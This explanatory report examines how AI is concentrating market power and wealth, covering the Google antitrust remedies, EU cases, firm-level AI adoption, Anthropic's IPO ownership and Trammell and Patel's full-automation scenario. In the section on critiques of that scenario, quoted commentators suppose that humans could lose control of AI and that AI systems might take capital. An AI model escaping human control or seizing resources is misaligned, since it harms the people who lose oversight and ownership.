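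The order covers Google's dealings with other companies but leaves Google free to promote Gemini in its own products. A phone maker can now install both Google's app store and a rival's chatbot, but Google can still build Gemini into Chrome and put AI Mode at the top of its search page. It can also keep paying for default placement, as long as the agreements aren't exclusive and end within a year. Small AI companies may struggle to match those payments. Perplexity did persuade Motorola to install its app on new phones, but not on the home screen, and users can't start it by voice.

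In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) argues that the courts have left Google with the means it used to break the law. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government. He wrote just after a second judge, in an online advertising case, also declined to break up Google. The growth of ChatGPT and Claude gives Mehta's caution some support, since neither needed a court to end Google's default placements. Their growth is weaker evidence about conventional search, where Google still had no serious rival when Mehta ruled.

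The order is supposed to last six years, but an appeals court may change it. The government and a group of states gave notice of appeal in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that they want the court to overturn the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google wants the court to overturn the finding that it broke the law. The court had not set a hearing date by 21 October, when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). Both sides have asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

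In May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing part of the order during the appeal because it was still months away from taking effect, as MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reported. ChatGPT's growth up to then therefore happened without Google's data.

### European cases about access to users

European authorities have intervened more directly in how AI products are distributed. In late 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to exclude general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, while keeping its own Meta AI in the app. That December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms, and the European Commission opened an investigation covering the rest of the European Economic Area. The case is an unusually clear example of power over distribution, because the owner of a channel with billions of users was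 closing it to competitors.

The Commission has also used the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest online platforms. In January 2026 it began to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses, and how it must share search data, including with chatbot providers. Two months earlier, it had opened inquiries into whether the act should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Opening a case doesn't establish that a company broke the law. The Android proceedings address how Google treats Gemini inside its own software, which the American order largely leaves alone.

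### Why AI might favour large firms in other industries

Most companies will never sell an AI model, but they may use one to lower their costs or improve their products. The main reason economists expect the biggest companies to gain most comes from *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) by Autor, Dorn and colleagues. When customers can compare sellers more easily, or technology makes it easier to serve a large market, sales move towards *superstar firms*, which are much more productive than their competitors, and the industry becomes more concentrated.

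A standard model of competition shows how a modest advantage can grow. If firm A has lower costs than firm B, and both add the same percentage to their costs when setting prices, the ratio of A's sales to B's is

S = (c_B / c_A)^(σ − 1)

where c_A and c_B are the two firms' costs per unit, and σ measures how readily customers move to a cheaper seller. Suppose A's costs are 20 per cent lower than B's. If σ is 3, A sells about 1.6 times as much as B. If σ is 6, because customers can compare prices easily, A sells about 3.1 times as much.

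AI could change this ratio in either direction. Keep σ at 6 and suppose AI cuts the costs of any firm that uses it by a tenth:

| Who uses AI | A's sales as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|
| Neither firm | 3.1 |
| Both firms | 3.1 |
| Only A, the leader | 5.2 |
| Only B, the smaller firm | 1.8 |

If a market leader and its rival use AI equally well, customers gain from lower prices but the leader's advantage stays the same. AI makes the leader more dominant only if the leader uses it first, uses it better or has something valuable to combine it with.

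Autor and colleagues tested the superstar theory with American census data from 1982 to 2012. In the average manufacturing industry, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from about 38 to 43 per cent, and in retail it roughly doubled to about 30 per cent. Industries that became more concentrated also tended to innovate faster, which suggests that concentration rose partly because efficient firms grew, and not only because established firms blocked competitors. But weaker enforcement of competition law could also have raised concentration, and the data end ten years before ChatGPT was released.

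### Companies that invested before ChatGPT

The most detailed study of AI and company growth is *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024) by Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson. Companies rarely report what they spend on AI, so the economists used the online résumés of hundreds of millions of workers to estimate what share of each company's staff had AI skills. They compared changes in this share with the growth of American listed companies between 2010 and 2018.

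Companies that hired more AI specialists grew faster. An increase of one standard deviation (roughly a typical difference between firms) in the share of AI workers was associated with 19.5 per cent more sales over eight years, or a little over 2 per cent a year. It was also associated with 18.1 per cent more employment and a 22.3 per cent higher market value over the same period. The gains went mainly to firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

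Fast-growing companies can afford more AI staff, so the growth might have come first. To account for this possibility, Babina and her co-authors used the fact that some companies had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research. When demand for AI graduates took off, those companies found them easier to hire, for reasons that had little to do with their own recent growth. The results were similar, which makes it more likely that AI caused the growth, though companies with ties to strong universities may differ in other ways too.

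The growth came mainly from new products, and the study found no clear rise in productivity. Marciniak cites the study as evidence about generative AI, but its data end four years before ChatGPT was released. In the 2010s, a company needed specialists to build AI systems and usually a lot of its own data to train them, which gave large firms an advantage. Now a shop or law firm can rent a model someone else has trained, and the price of using one has been falling quickly.

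### Can small firms catch up?

For a firm with yearly costs C, adopting AI makes sense if

s × C > F

where s is the share of costs that AI would save and F is the yearly cost of adopting it. Suppose AI saves 2 per cent. If a firm needs a team of specialists costing $1 million a year, adoption pays only for firms with costs above $50 million. If it needs only $5,000 for subscriptions and training, the threshold falls to $250,000. Generative AI may therefore help small firms most, simply because many large ones could already afford the older kind.

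Before generative AI, the largest American firms were far more likely than others to have used AI. *AI Adoption in America* (2024), by McElheran, Li and colleagues, draws on a US Census Bureau survey answered by about 850,000 firms. By 2018, fewer than 6 per cent of firms had used any of the AI-related technologies in the survey, but most of the very largest had.

Large firms were still well ahead in 2025. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, reports the share of firms using AI by number of employees:

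| Employees | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 | 11% | 17% |
| 50 to 249 | 21% | 30% |
| 250 or more | 41% | 55% |

Whether small firms are catching up depends on how one measures the gap. The difference in AI use between the largest and smallest groups of firms widened from 30 to 38 percentage points. But the share of small firms using AI grew by about half, compared with a third for large firms, so the ratio between the two rates fell from about 3.7 to 3.2. This pattern is common midway through a technology's spread, when large firms have adopted early and adoption among small firms is growing from a low base.

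Surveys like this also exaggerate the advantage of large firms, because they count a company as a user if any part of it uses AI. If every department in every company had the same 10 per cent chance of using AI, independently of the others, a firm with one department would have a 10 per cent chance of counting as a user, while a firm with ten would have a 65 per cent chance.

The Census Bureau's more frequent survey of American businesses found a smaller gap. The share of firms that said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 per cent in August 2025. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was roughly 12 to 14 per cent that summer. The European and American figures aren't directly comparable, but the American ones suggest that large firms' lead is modest when measured by recent use in production.

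Adoption is also a poor guide to who gains. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), by Otis and colleagues, describes an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group access to an AI business adviser through WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to their businesses. Owners who had been doing well beforehand did better with the adviser, while those who had been struggling did worse, apparently because they asked it about harder problems. The adviser therefore widened the gap between stronger and weaker small firms.

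That experiment used an early model, and later ones may give better advice. It also studied existing businesses, while the small firms that benefit most may be start-ups, which can use AI for programming, design or bookkeeping and so need fewer employees to begin with. If this makes it cheaper to enter many industries, incumbents will face more competitors even if they use AI just as well. But Teece's point about complementary assets still applies, because the scarcer assets matter more when everybody can rent the same model. A three-person company may now be able to write software as good as a large competitor's, but it can't use AI to generate twenty years of customer records or a trusted name.

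There is little direct evidence so far on which effect is stronger. An OECD study of AI and competition using company-level data, by Calligaris and colleagues, was still forthcoming when the OECD published its 2026 policy brief. Small firms' prospects also depend on whether they can buy the same models as large firms. The OECD warns that AI developers could limit their most capable models to selected customers, which would favour large incumbents in fields such as finance and cybersecurity.

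## Who is getting the new wealth?

A company's gains belong to its shareholders, so market share alone can't show which people AI is making rich. Most AI developers keep their ownership records private. Anthropic had to publish much of its ownership record to become the first major AI developer listed on the stock market, on 19 November 2026. It is a new entrant, but incumbents own a large part of it.

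### Counting the shares

Investors paid $83 a share in Anthropic's initial public offering. They bought 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), and seven companies bought another 313 million privately at the same price. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17. News reports gave very different values for the company. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gave about $1.75 trillion, while Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026) gave $1.27 trillion.

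The two published figures differ because they use different share counts. A *basic* count includes only shares that already exist. A *fully diluted* count adds shares the company has promised, such as employee awards that have yet to take effect. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports 13.22 billion basic shares and 18.14 billion fully diluted shares, based on the final prospectus. At $97.17 each, these come to $1.28 trillion and $1.76 trillion, close to the published figures.

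The banks that handled the sale then bought an extra 147 million shares, which raised the basic count to 13.37 billion and the fully diluted count to 18.28 billion. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth $1.11 trillion on the basic count and $1.52 trillion on the fully diluted one. The basic count is better for showing who owns the company now, and the fully diluted count for showing who is likely to own it later.

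### Dividing up Anthropic

The calculation below uses the $83 price and both counts. The founders' total of 1.67 billion shares comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The employee awards come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), after subtracting the $5.2 billion that employees would pay to use their options.

| Owner | Value, basic count | Share | Value, fully diluted | Share |
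|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $161bn | 14.5% | $289bn | 19.1% |
| Google | $147bn | 13.3% | $147bn | 9.7% |
| Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC | $16bn | 1.4% | $16bn | 1.1% |
| Seven founders | $139bn | 12.5% | $139bn | 9.1% |
| Employees' options and share awards | – | – | $227bn | 15.0% |
| Buyers in the public offering | $94bn | 8.4% | $94bn | 6.2% |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | 6.3% | $70bn | 4.6% |
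| Earlier investors, and shares employees already own | $483bn | 43.5% | $483bn | 31.8% |
| Other promised shares | – | – | $52bn | 3.5% |
| Total | $1,109bn | 100% | $1,518bn | 100% |

The row for earlier investors is what remains after subtracting the other rows, so it is the least certain. The founders' row includes about 20 million options and awards that also appear in the employees' row, but this changes the totals very little.

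Amazon and Google each own more of Anthropic than its seven founders do together. Along with six other incumbents, they hold 29 per cent of the company on a basic count and 30 per cent on a fully diluted one.

Anthropic's founders and employees hold at least 24 per cent of the company on a fully diluted basis. Most of them are probably newly rich, since few people are rich before they join a start-up. The founders have about $20 billion each, as much as Rupert Murdoch's whole family, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). Employees' options and awards average $44 million per person, but early employees have far more than recent ones. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that at least 400 early hires had stakes worth $100 million or more at the offer price.

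The earlier investors are harder to classify. Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors, none of which owns more than 5 per cent, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The investment firm Iconiq put in more than $6 billion and has a stake worth over $26 billion. Sound Ventures, a fund co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher, turned $435 million into about $7 billion. Funds like these mostly invest the money of people and institutions that are already wealthy. If they own two-thirds of the shares in that row, incumbents hold about half of Anthropic in total.

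Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, but even they can't choose most of the board. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this vote elects three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four.

### Who made a profit

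The people who bought at $83 had just paid $94 billion for shares worth $94 billion, so they had made no profit. Amazon and Google had together invested about $51 billion, including $10 billion that Google paid in the November sale, and their shares were worth $308 billion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts their paper profit at roughly $260 billion.

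Amazon did especially well because it lent Anthropic money early in return for notes that convert into shares. It lent $6.2 billion, and the notes convert into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. At $83 a share, those shares are worth $153 billion, nearly 25 times the loans. A limit on Amazon's stake has so far kept it from converting most of the notes, so its stake is larger on the fully diluted count, which includes the shares it could still get by converting.

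Amazon and Google could make their deals with Anthropic because they already had the cash and data centres it needed, so their share of the new wealth clearly adds to an existing concentration. The founders' wealth is a new concentration, though they gained it in a familiar way.

### What suppliers gain from contracts

Suppliers also profit from selling to Anthropic, whether or not they own any of it. Anthropic has committed to paying them roughly $900 billion, most of which will cover their own costs. At an assumed profit margin of 30 per cent, they would make about $270 billion, compared with the $324 billion of Anthropic shares that the eight companies in the table own. The profits would arrive over a decade, so they are worth less than the same amount today.

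Contracts matter far more to some of Anthropic's suppliers than to others. Broadcom owns only about $1 billion of Anthropic stock, but it will collect $125.2 billion in rent over five years on the chips it leases to the company. At a 30 per cent margin, that would be a profit of nearly $38 billion, so counting only shareholdings would miss almost all of Broadcom's gain. At the same margin, Google's minimum contract of $121.3 billion would earn it $36 billion, about a quarter of the value of its Anthropic shares.

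Cloud companies also take a fee when customers buy Anthropic's models through their marketplaces. These sales made up 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 44 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Incumbents can therefore profit from owning shares in Anthropic, renting it computing power and selling its models.

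### OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft, an incumbent cloud company, held about 27 per cent of it, similar to the combined share of Anthropic held by Amazon and Google. OpenAI's non-profit foundation held 26 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. Private trading in July 2026 implied a value of $908 billion for OpenAI, according to *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). At that price, Microsoft's stake would have been worth about $245 billion if its share had not changed, though selling new shares to other investors would have reduced that share.

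Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in who holds the entrants' share. Anthropic's founders own an eighth of the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and co-founder, received no shares in its 2025 restructuring, and a charitable foundation received a large stake instead. Two entrants of similar importance can therefore have very different effects on private wealth.

Nvidia's rise has created more wealth than either of them. The company was worth about $420 billion when ChatGPT came out and $3.6 trillion in November 2026. That increase of roughly $3.2 trillion is nearly three times Anthropic's value on the basic count. Nvidia was already a large listed company in 2022, so most of this gain went to people and funds that could afford its shares, though many of them bought after the boom began.

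SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth about $1.95 trillion in November. Some of that value comes from its rockets and satellites, but the part that comes from AI has greatly enriched Elon Musk, who was already rich and powerful.

### New billionaires and the share held by the top

Rich lists can show whether newcomers or people already at the top account for most of the growth in wealth at the top. Americans needed $3.8 billion to make Forbes's 2025 list of the 400 richest, whose combined wealth was $6.6 trillion. A newcomer contributes only their wealth above that threshold to the growth under Gomez's method.

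If Anthropic's seven founders, with $19.8 billion each, replaced seven people at the threshold of the list, they would add $112 billion, or 1.7 per cent of its total. Musk was already on the list with $428 billion, and Fore cites a Bloomberg estimate of $900 billion for November 2026. That increase of $472 billion is about 7 per cent of the list's total, and about four times what the seven founders would add together.

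The comparison leaves out newcomers from other AI companies, and much of Musk's gain has little to do with AI. Forbes and Bloomberg also value fortunes differently. But the comparison shows why a long list of new AI billionaires is a poor guide to their share of the growth in top fortunes.

Musk's fortune is large even by historical standards. John D. Rockefeller's wealth peaked at about 2 per cent of America's yearly output, which Fore puts at roughly $600 billion today. Musk's wealth is about 3 per cent of yearly output. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned of a concentration of wealth that "will break society".

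Broader measures have changed much less. The Federal Reserve estimated that the richest 1 per cent of American households owned 31.7 per cent of household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since its series began in 1989. The share had been close to 30 per cent for most of the previous decade. The increase can't all be due to AI, since house prices, interest rates and taxes also affect the figure.

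Anthropic's value of $1.11 trillion is small compared with the roughly $175 trillion that American households own. If the richest 1 per cent received all of Anthropic's value, their share of household wealth would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points. The seven founders' shares equal less than 0.1 per cent of household wealth. AI could create many very large fortunes before the top 1 per cent's share changed noticeably, so figures for much smaller groups are more useful for detecting its effects.

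### How much reaches ordinary savers

Many people own small stakes in the companies behind the AI boom through retirement accounts, index funds and pensions. About 58 per cent of American families owned shares directly or indirectly in 2022. Some pension funds invested in AI developers well before the public could. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, for example, joined a funding round for Anthropic in September 2025, so some of the gains will go to Canadian teachers.

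But most families own little stock. Outside pension plans, the richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of all household shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half hold about 1 per cent. If Amazon's and Google's $260 billion paper profit reached households in those proportions, the poorer half would get $2.6 billion, or about $40 per household. This is a rough illustration, because pension funds and foreign investors also own these companies.

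Ordinary savers also tend to invest after prices have risen. According to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), investors in Anthropic's last private funding round paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share in spring 2026. By the time anyone could buy through an ordinary brokerage account, the price was at least 41 per cent higher. Funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, did not hold Anthropic directly when it listed, because it had not yet joined the index. They do hold Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so ordinary savers have had more exposure to the gains of established companies than to those of new ones.

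### Can the founders give it away?

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80 per cent of their shares in the company to philanthropic causes. At $83 a share, the gifts would total about $111 billion and leave each founder with $4 billion, just enough for a place on Forbes's 2025 list. The pledges are not legally binding, according to Anthropic's prospectus.

Giving away shares doesn't necessarily mean giving up power. Amodei has put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them. He has written that the leaders of the AI boom should be willing to "give away both their wealth and their power", but the founders' pledge covers only wealth. Their majority in general shareholder votes comes from a separate special share, which has no claim on profits and is not part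 of the pledge.

Anthropic has also set aside 847 million shares, worth $70 billion, in its Public Benefit Fund. The fund could spread some of the new wealth widely, but whoever chooses its grants will have considerable influence over organisations that apply for them.

### Data centres and the wealth behind them

Schneier and Sanders worry in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* that the debate over data centres distracts from the political and financial influence of AI companies. Anthropic's case supports their concern, because the company rents nearly all its compute. A town that refuses a data centre may protect its electricity supply or landscape without changing who owns Anthropic or how its profits are divided. Policies aimed at the owners, such as taxes on large capital gains or limits on investments by suppliers, would more directly affect how the new wealth is distributed.

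The argument is weaker for Amazon and Google. They obtained their valuable stakes partly because they had data centres to offer, so the buildings and the wealth are closely connected. Local opposition could even help them if it made new data centres scarce and let owners of existing ones charge higher rents.

### What if the share price collapses?

Most of this wealth exists only on paper. Anthropic's founders each sold about 3.4 million shares for $280 million, or 1.4 per cent of their holdings. On the second day of trading, the share price fell from $97.17 to $88.91, which reduced the founders' combined fortune by about $14 billion.

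The price could fall much further. Cameron quotes David Trainer, who runs the investment research firm New Constructs, calling Anthropic's business model "terribly unprofitable". Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford, said the valuation assumes that Anthropic "wins at absolutely everything". Before the sale, when reports suggested a valuation of $2 trillion, Cape Fear Advisors calculated the possible ten-year returns for a buyer at that price. If revenue reached about $193 billion in the next year and then grew as fast as Google's parent company did in its best decade, the buyer would earn 11 to 14 per cent a year. If it reached only $82 billion, the buyer would earn 2 to 4.5 per cent, less than a US government bond pays.

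A crash would not hurt all shareholders equally, because they paid such different prices. Suppose the price fell by 80 per cent from the offer price, to $16.60:

| Owner | Average paid per share | Value after the fall | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | Almost nothing | $28bn | About $28bn profit |
| Amazon | $9.30 | $32bn | $14bn profit |
| Google | $18.60 | $29bn | $4bn loss |
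| Buyers in the public offering | $83.00 | $19bn | $75bn loss |

Amazon's figures leave out the notes it has not yet converted, so its profit would probably be larger. Amazon and Google could also lose rent if Anthropic were unable to honour its contracts.

The founders would still have about $4 billion each, while the public buyers would have lost most of their money. A collapse would greatly reduce the wealth that AI has created at the top, but the earliest shareholders would still have gained.

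## What changes if AI can replace most human labour?

Most people live mainly on their wages, so whether employers will keep paying for their work matters more to them than who owns Anthropic. Slightly more than half of what American businesses produce still goes to workers, because machines need people to run them. If AI removed that need, almost all income might go to the owners of capital, meaning everything productive apart from labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre.

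### Why more machines have usually raised wages

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why saving by the rich has not made inequality grow for ever. Extra capital lowered the return on capital and raised wages, so the process corrected itself. They use hammers as an example. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so when hammers are plentiful, each one earns its owner less and people who can swing one are in greater demand.

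Trammell and Patel were responding to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until something like a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. They think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

The disagreement turns on the *elasticity of substitution*, a number that says how easily machines can replace workers in production. It appears as σ in the constant-elasticity production function, a standard formula for an economy's output:

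Y = A × [a K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where Y is output, K capital, L labour, A the level of technology and a the weight on capital. If firms pay for each input according to what a little more of it would add to output, then

capital income / labour income = (a / (1 − a)) × (K / L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so more capital per worker reduces capital's share of income, whereas it raises that share when σ is above 1. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that the shares never change when σ is exactly 1, as Robert Solow's original growth model assumed.

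Suppose capital's income starts at 40 per cent of the total, or 0.67 times labour's income, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, the ratio of capital income to labour income is multiplied by 10⁻¹, and capital's share drops to about 6 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, the ratio is multiplied by 10^½, which raises it to 2.1 and capital's share to about 68 per cent.

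| Elasticity | Capital's share | Output | Total capital income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1.6 times as much | 0.24 times as much | 2.4 times as much |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times as much | 2.5 times as much | 2.5 times as much |
| 2 | 68% | 3.5 times as much | 5.9 times as much | 1.9 times as much |

In the first row, owners have ten times as much capital but earn only a quarter as much from it. Wages rise in all three rows, even where labour's share falls, so a falling share doesn't prove that workers are getting poorer. However, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI separately from ordinary equipment and finds that more AI lowers labour's share whenever the elasticity between the two is above 1, and lowers wages too once it passes about 3.

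Most evidence so far puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. But those estimates describe machines that needed operators, and may not apply to machines that can do the operator's job. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds that the elasticity may not be stable.

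### Could capital take all the income?

Trammell and Patel define *full automation* as a state in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. People could still work, perhaps for high wages, but production would no longer depend on them. Robots could build and run more robots, so each new one would stay useful however many already existed. The share of income going to the robots' owners would approach 100 per cent.

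Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will approach 100 per cent. It could stop at 60 or 70 per cent. To approach 100 per cent, either people must have no advantage left in any task, or capital must keep growing forever. Capital can keep growing only if each additional machine earns enough to cover its depreciation (its yearly loss of value) and still make people willing to save rather than spend.

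The formula shows how demanding this is. Suppose an economy has an output of 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to the owners of capital worth 400, so capital earns 10 per cent a year before depreciation. If capital loses 3 per cent of its value a year and savers want another 3 per cent, it has to earn at least 6 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, the return falls to 6 per cent once there is nine times as much capital per worker, and accumulation stops. Capital then receives two-thirds of income, and wages have risen from 60 to 108.

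Better technology could change the result. If it doubled what the economy could produce from the same inputs, the return would never fall below 8 per cent and capital would grow without limit. But Albrecht points out that rapid progress also makes existing machines obsolete. He considers depreciation of 30 per cent a year plausible for advanced AI hardware, which would raise the required return in this example to 33 per cent.

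That objection is weaker than it looks, because the progress that makes old machines obsolete also makes their replacements cheaper or better. Albrecht himself says that robots building robots could lower the cost of investment. Under his argument, Trammell and Patel's outcome is still possible, but it depends on several conditions that they mostly assume.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, objects that people will still want things made or done by other people. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he notes that 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and 1 per cent two centuries later. Machines took over most farm work, and people moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He expects demand for human artists, entertainers and companions to survive even if machines are technically better at everything.

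Trammell and Patel addressed this kind of objection in a note added to their essay in January 2026. Full automation in their sense requires only that customers don't shift their spending rapidly towards human work as machine-made alternatives become plentiful, not that robots replace every athlete or artist. The disagreement is therefore largely about future tastes, which nobody can measure yet. Even a small preference for human work could support good incomes in a very rich economy. If output grew twentyfold and labour's share fell from 60 to 10 per cent, workers' total income would still more than triple. But Thompson's own example, podcasting, shows the weakness of relying on such work, since one popular host can serve millions of listeners and leave little demand for the others.

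### Who would own the machines?

If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would be about as unequal as ownership. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

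Owning a home would not protect people much. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property. An ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the house's value comes from the building and from living near other people. The gains from automation would go mainly to shareholders, especially those of new companies built around AI.

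Under full automation, inequality could keep growing. The rich tend to save more of their income and earn higher returns, and falling returns on capital and rising wages would no longer narrow the gap. Suppose one family earns 10 per cent a year on its capital and reinvests 80 per cent of that, while another earns 8 per cent and reinvests half. Their fortunes grow by 8 and 4 per cent a year. If they start out equal, the first fortune is nearly seven times as large as the second after 50 years and over 40 times as large after 100.

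Access to private companies is one reason the rich earn more. Trammell and Patel calculate that privately held firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. They attribute this partly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. Large investors can afford to investigate such companies, while small ones usually have to wait for a stock market listing, as they did with Anthropic.

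Trammell and Patel acknowledge that small savers get some exposure to private companies through listed companies that own stakes in them, and that AI could make it easier to value private companies or pool small savings. They still think poor investors are unlikely ever to catch up with rich ones.

Two other forces that limit inequality would weaken. New entrepreneurs now displace some old fortunes, but under full automation AI systems would do the entrepreneurs' work, and people who already had capital would own those systems. Poor countries have been catching up by combining imported equipment with cheap labour, but that labour would lose its value. Oil and minerals could help a few countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of the world's income.

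Many critics object less to the economics than to the assumption that today's property rights would survive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that extreme inequality follows if people keep control of AI, remain the main owners of capital and can enforce their claims indefinitely, but he finds this combination implausible. He thinks that if AI systems could own property, the ones that invested best would end up with most of it, and that if they couldn't, they would find it very hard to do business.

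Mowshowitz quotes several people who share his doubts that property rights would survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares relying on human property law to waving an index card marked "I OWN YOU" at the sea. Oliver Habryka says property rights have not survived changes of this size in the past. Jan Kulveit calls it wishful thinking to expect shares in AI companies to keep their value after human labour has lost its value. Thompson also thinks a loss of control over AI is more realistic than a world in which extremely capable AI still obeys the property laws of 2025.

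These objections weaken the prediction that today's shareholders will own the future economy, but they are no reason to expect equality. AI systems, or whoever controlled them by force, might take the capital instead. Trammell and Patel's scenario depends on technology transforming almost everything about the economy while leaving the law of ownership in place, which would be an unusual combination.

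### Would a global tax on capital work?

Trammell and Patel think a high, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be global because owners could easily move their investments abroad. Tax havens stay small today partly because they have few workers, but if robots did the work, a haven could outgrow the countries trying to pressure it.

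Albrecht replies that global coordination would not solve the whole problem, because people can also avoid the tax by saving less. The economy in the earlier example shows what would follow. Suppose governments everywhere take 25 per cent of the return on capital after depreciation. Savers who want 3 per cent after tax now need 4 per cent before it, so people stop accumulating capital sooner. The long-run results are:

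| | No tax | 25% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, compared with the start | 9 times | 4 times |
| Wages | 108 | 84 |
| Tax revenue, all paid to workers | 0 | 16 |
| Workers' total income | 108 | 100 |
| Owners' income after tax and depreciation | 108 | 48 |

The tax makes workers about 7 per cent poorer, even though they receive all the revenue. It also cuts the owners' income by more than half. Someone who cares mainly about workers' living standards would reject the tax, as Albrecht does, but someone more concerned with inequality might accept it. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that the tax would slow growth but still want it.

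Albrecht's case is strongest during a transition in which most people still earn wages. If labour's share of income were close to zero, workers would have almost no wages to lose, and any payment from the tax would be a gain.

A much smaller tax might prevent poverty. Mowshowitz argues that in an extremely rich economy, a low tax rate could support everyone comfortably, and he would happily accept other people owning galaxies if he were rich and safe himself. A tax on spending would deter people less from saving than a tax on capital would, but it would leave ownership concentrated. Mowshowitz takes seriously the worry that great wealth turns into political power. This would matter even more if ordinary people lost the leverage their work now gives them.

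### Old fortunes with a new advantage

In Trammell and Patel's scenario, the winners would be the people who were richest when full automation arrived. Their capital would have an advantage that earlier capital lacked, because they could keep accumulating it without making labour scarcer and more expensive. A railway, by contrast, needed drivers, clerks and track crews however much its owner invested. This report therefore classifies the scenario as a new source of power that incumbents obtain, which fits neither of the simple answers about AI and existing wealth.

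Some of those owners might be newly rich. Anthropic's founders, for example, are newcomers now but would be among the established rich if full automation came in 2040. The current boom could therefore replace many of the richest people shortly before such changes largely stopped. Present fortunes matter more in this scenario, because a stake that would once have shrunk over a few generations might keep growing.

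### What the labour share shows so far

The *labour share* is the part of income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. In American non-farm businesses, it was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The Bureau's *Business Sector* (2026) data show that labour's share of all business output fell by about another 0.7 per cent in the third quarter.

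International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports a similar result on a broader measure, with employees' pay and benefits making up 49.6 per cent of all American income in the third quarter. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half.

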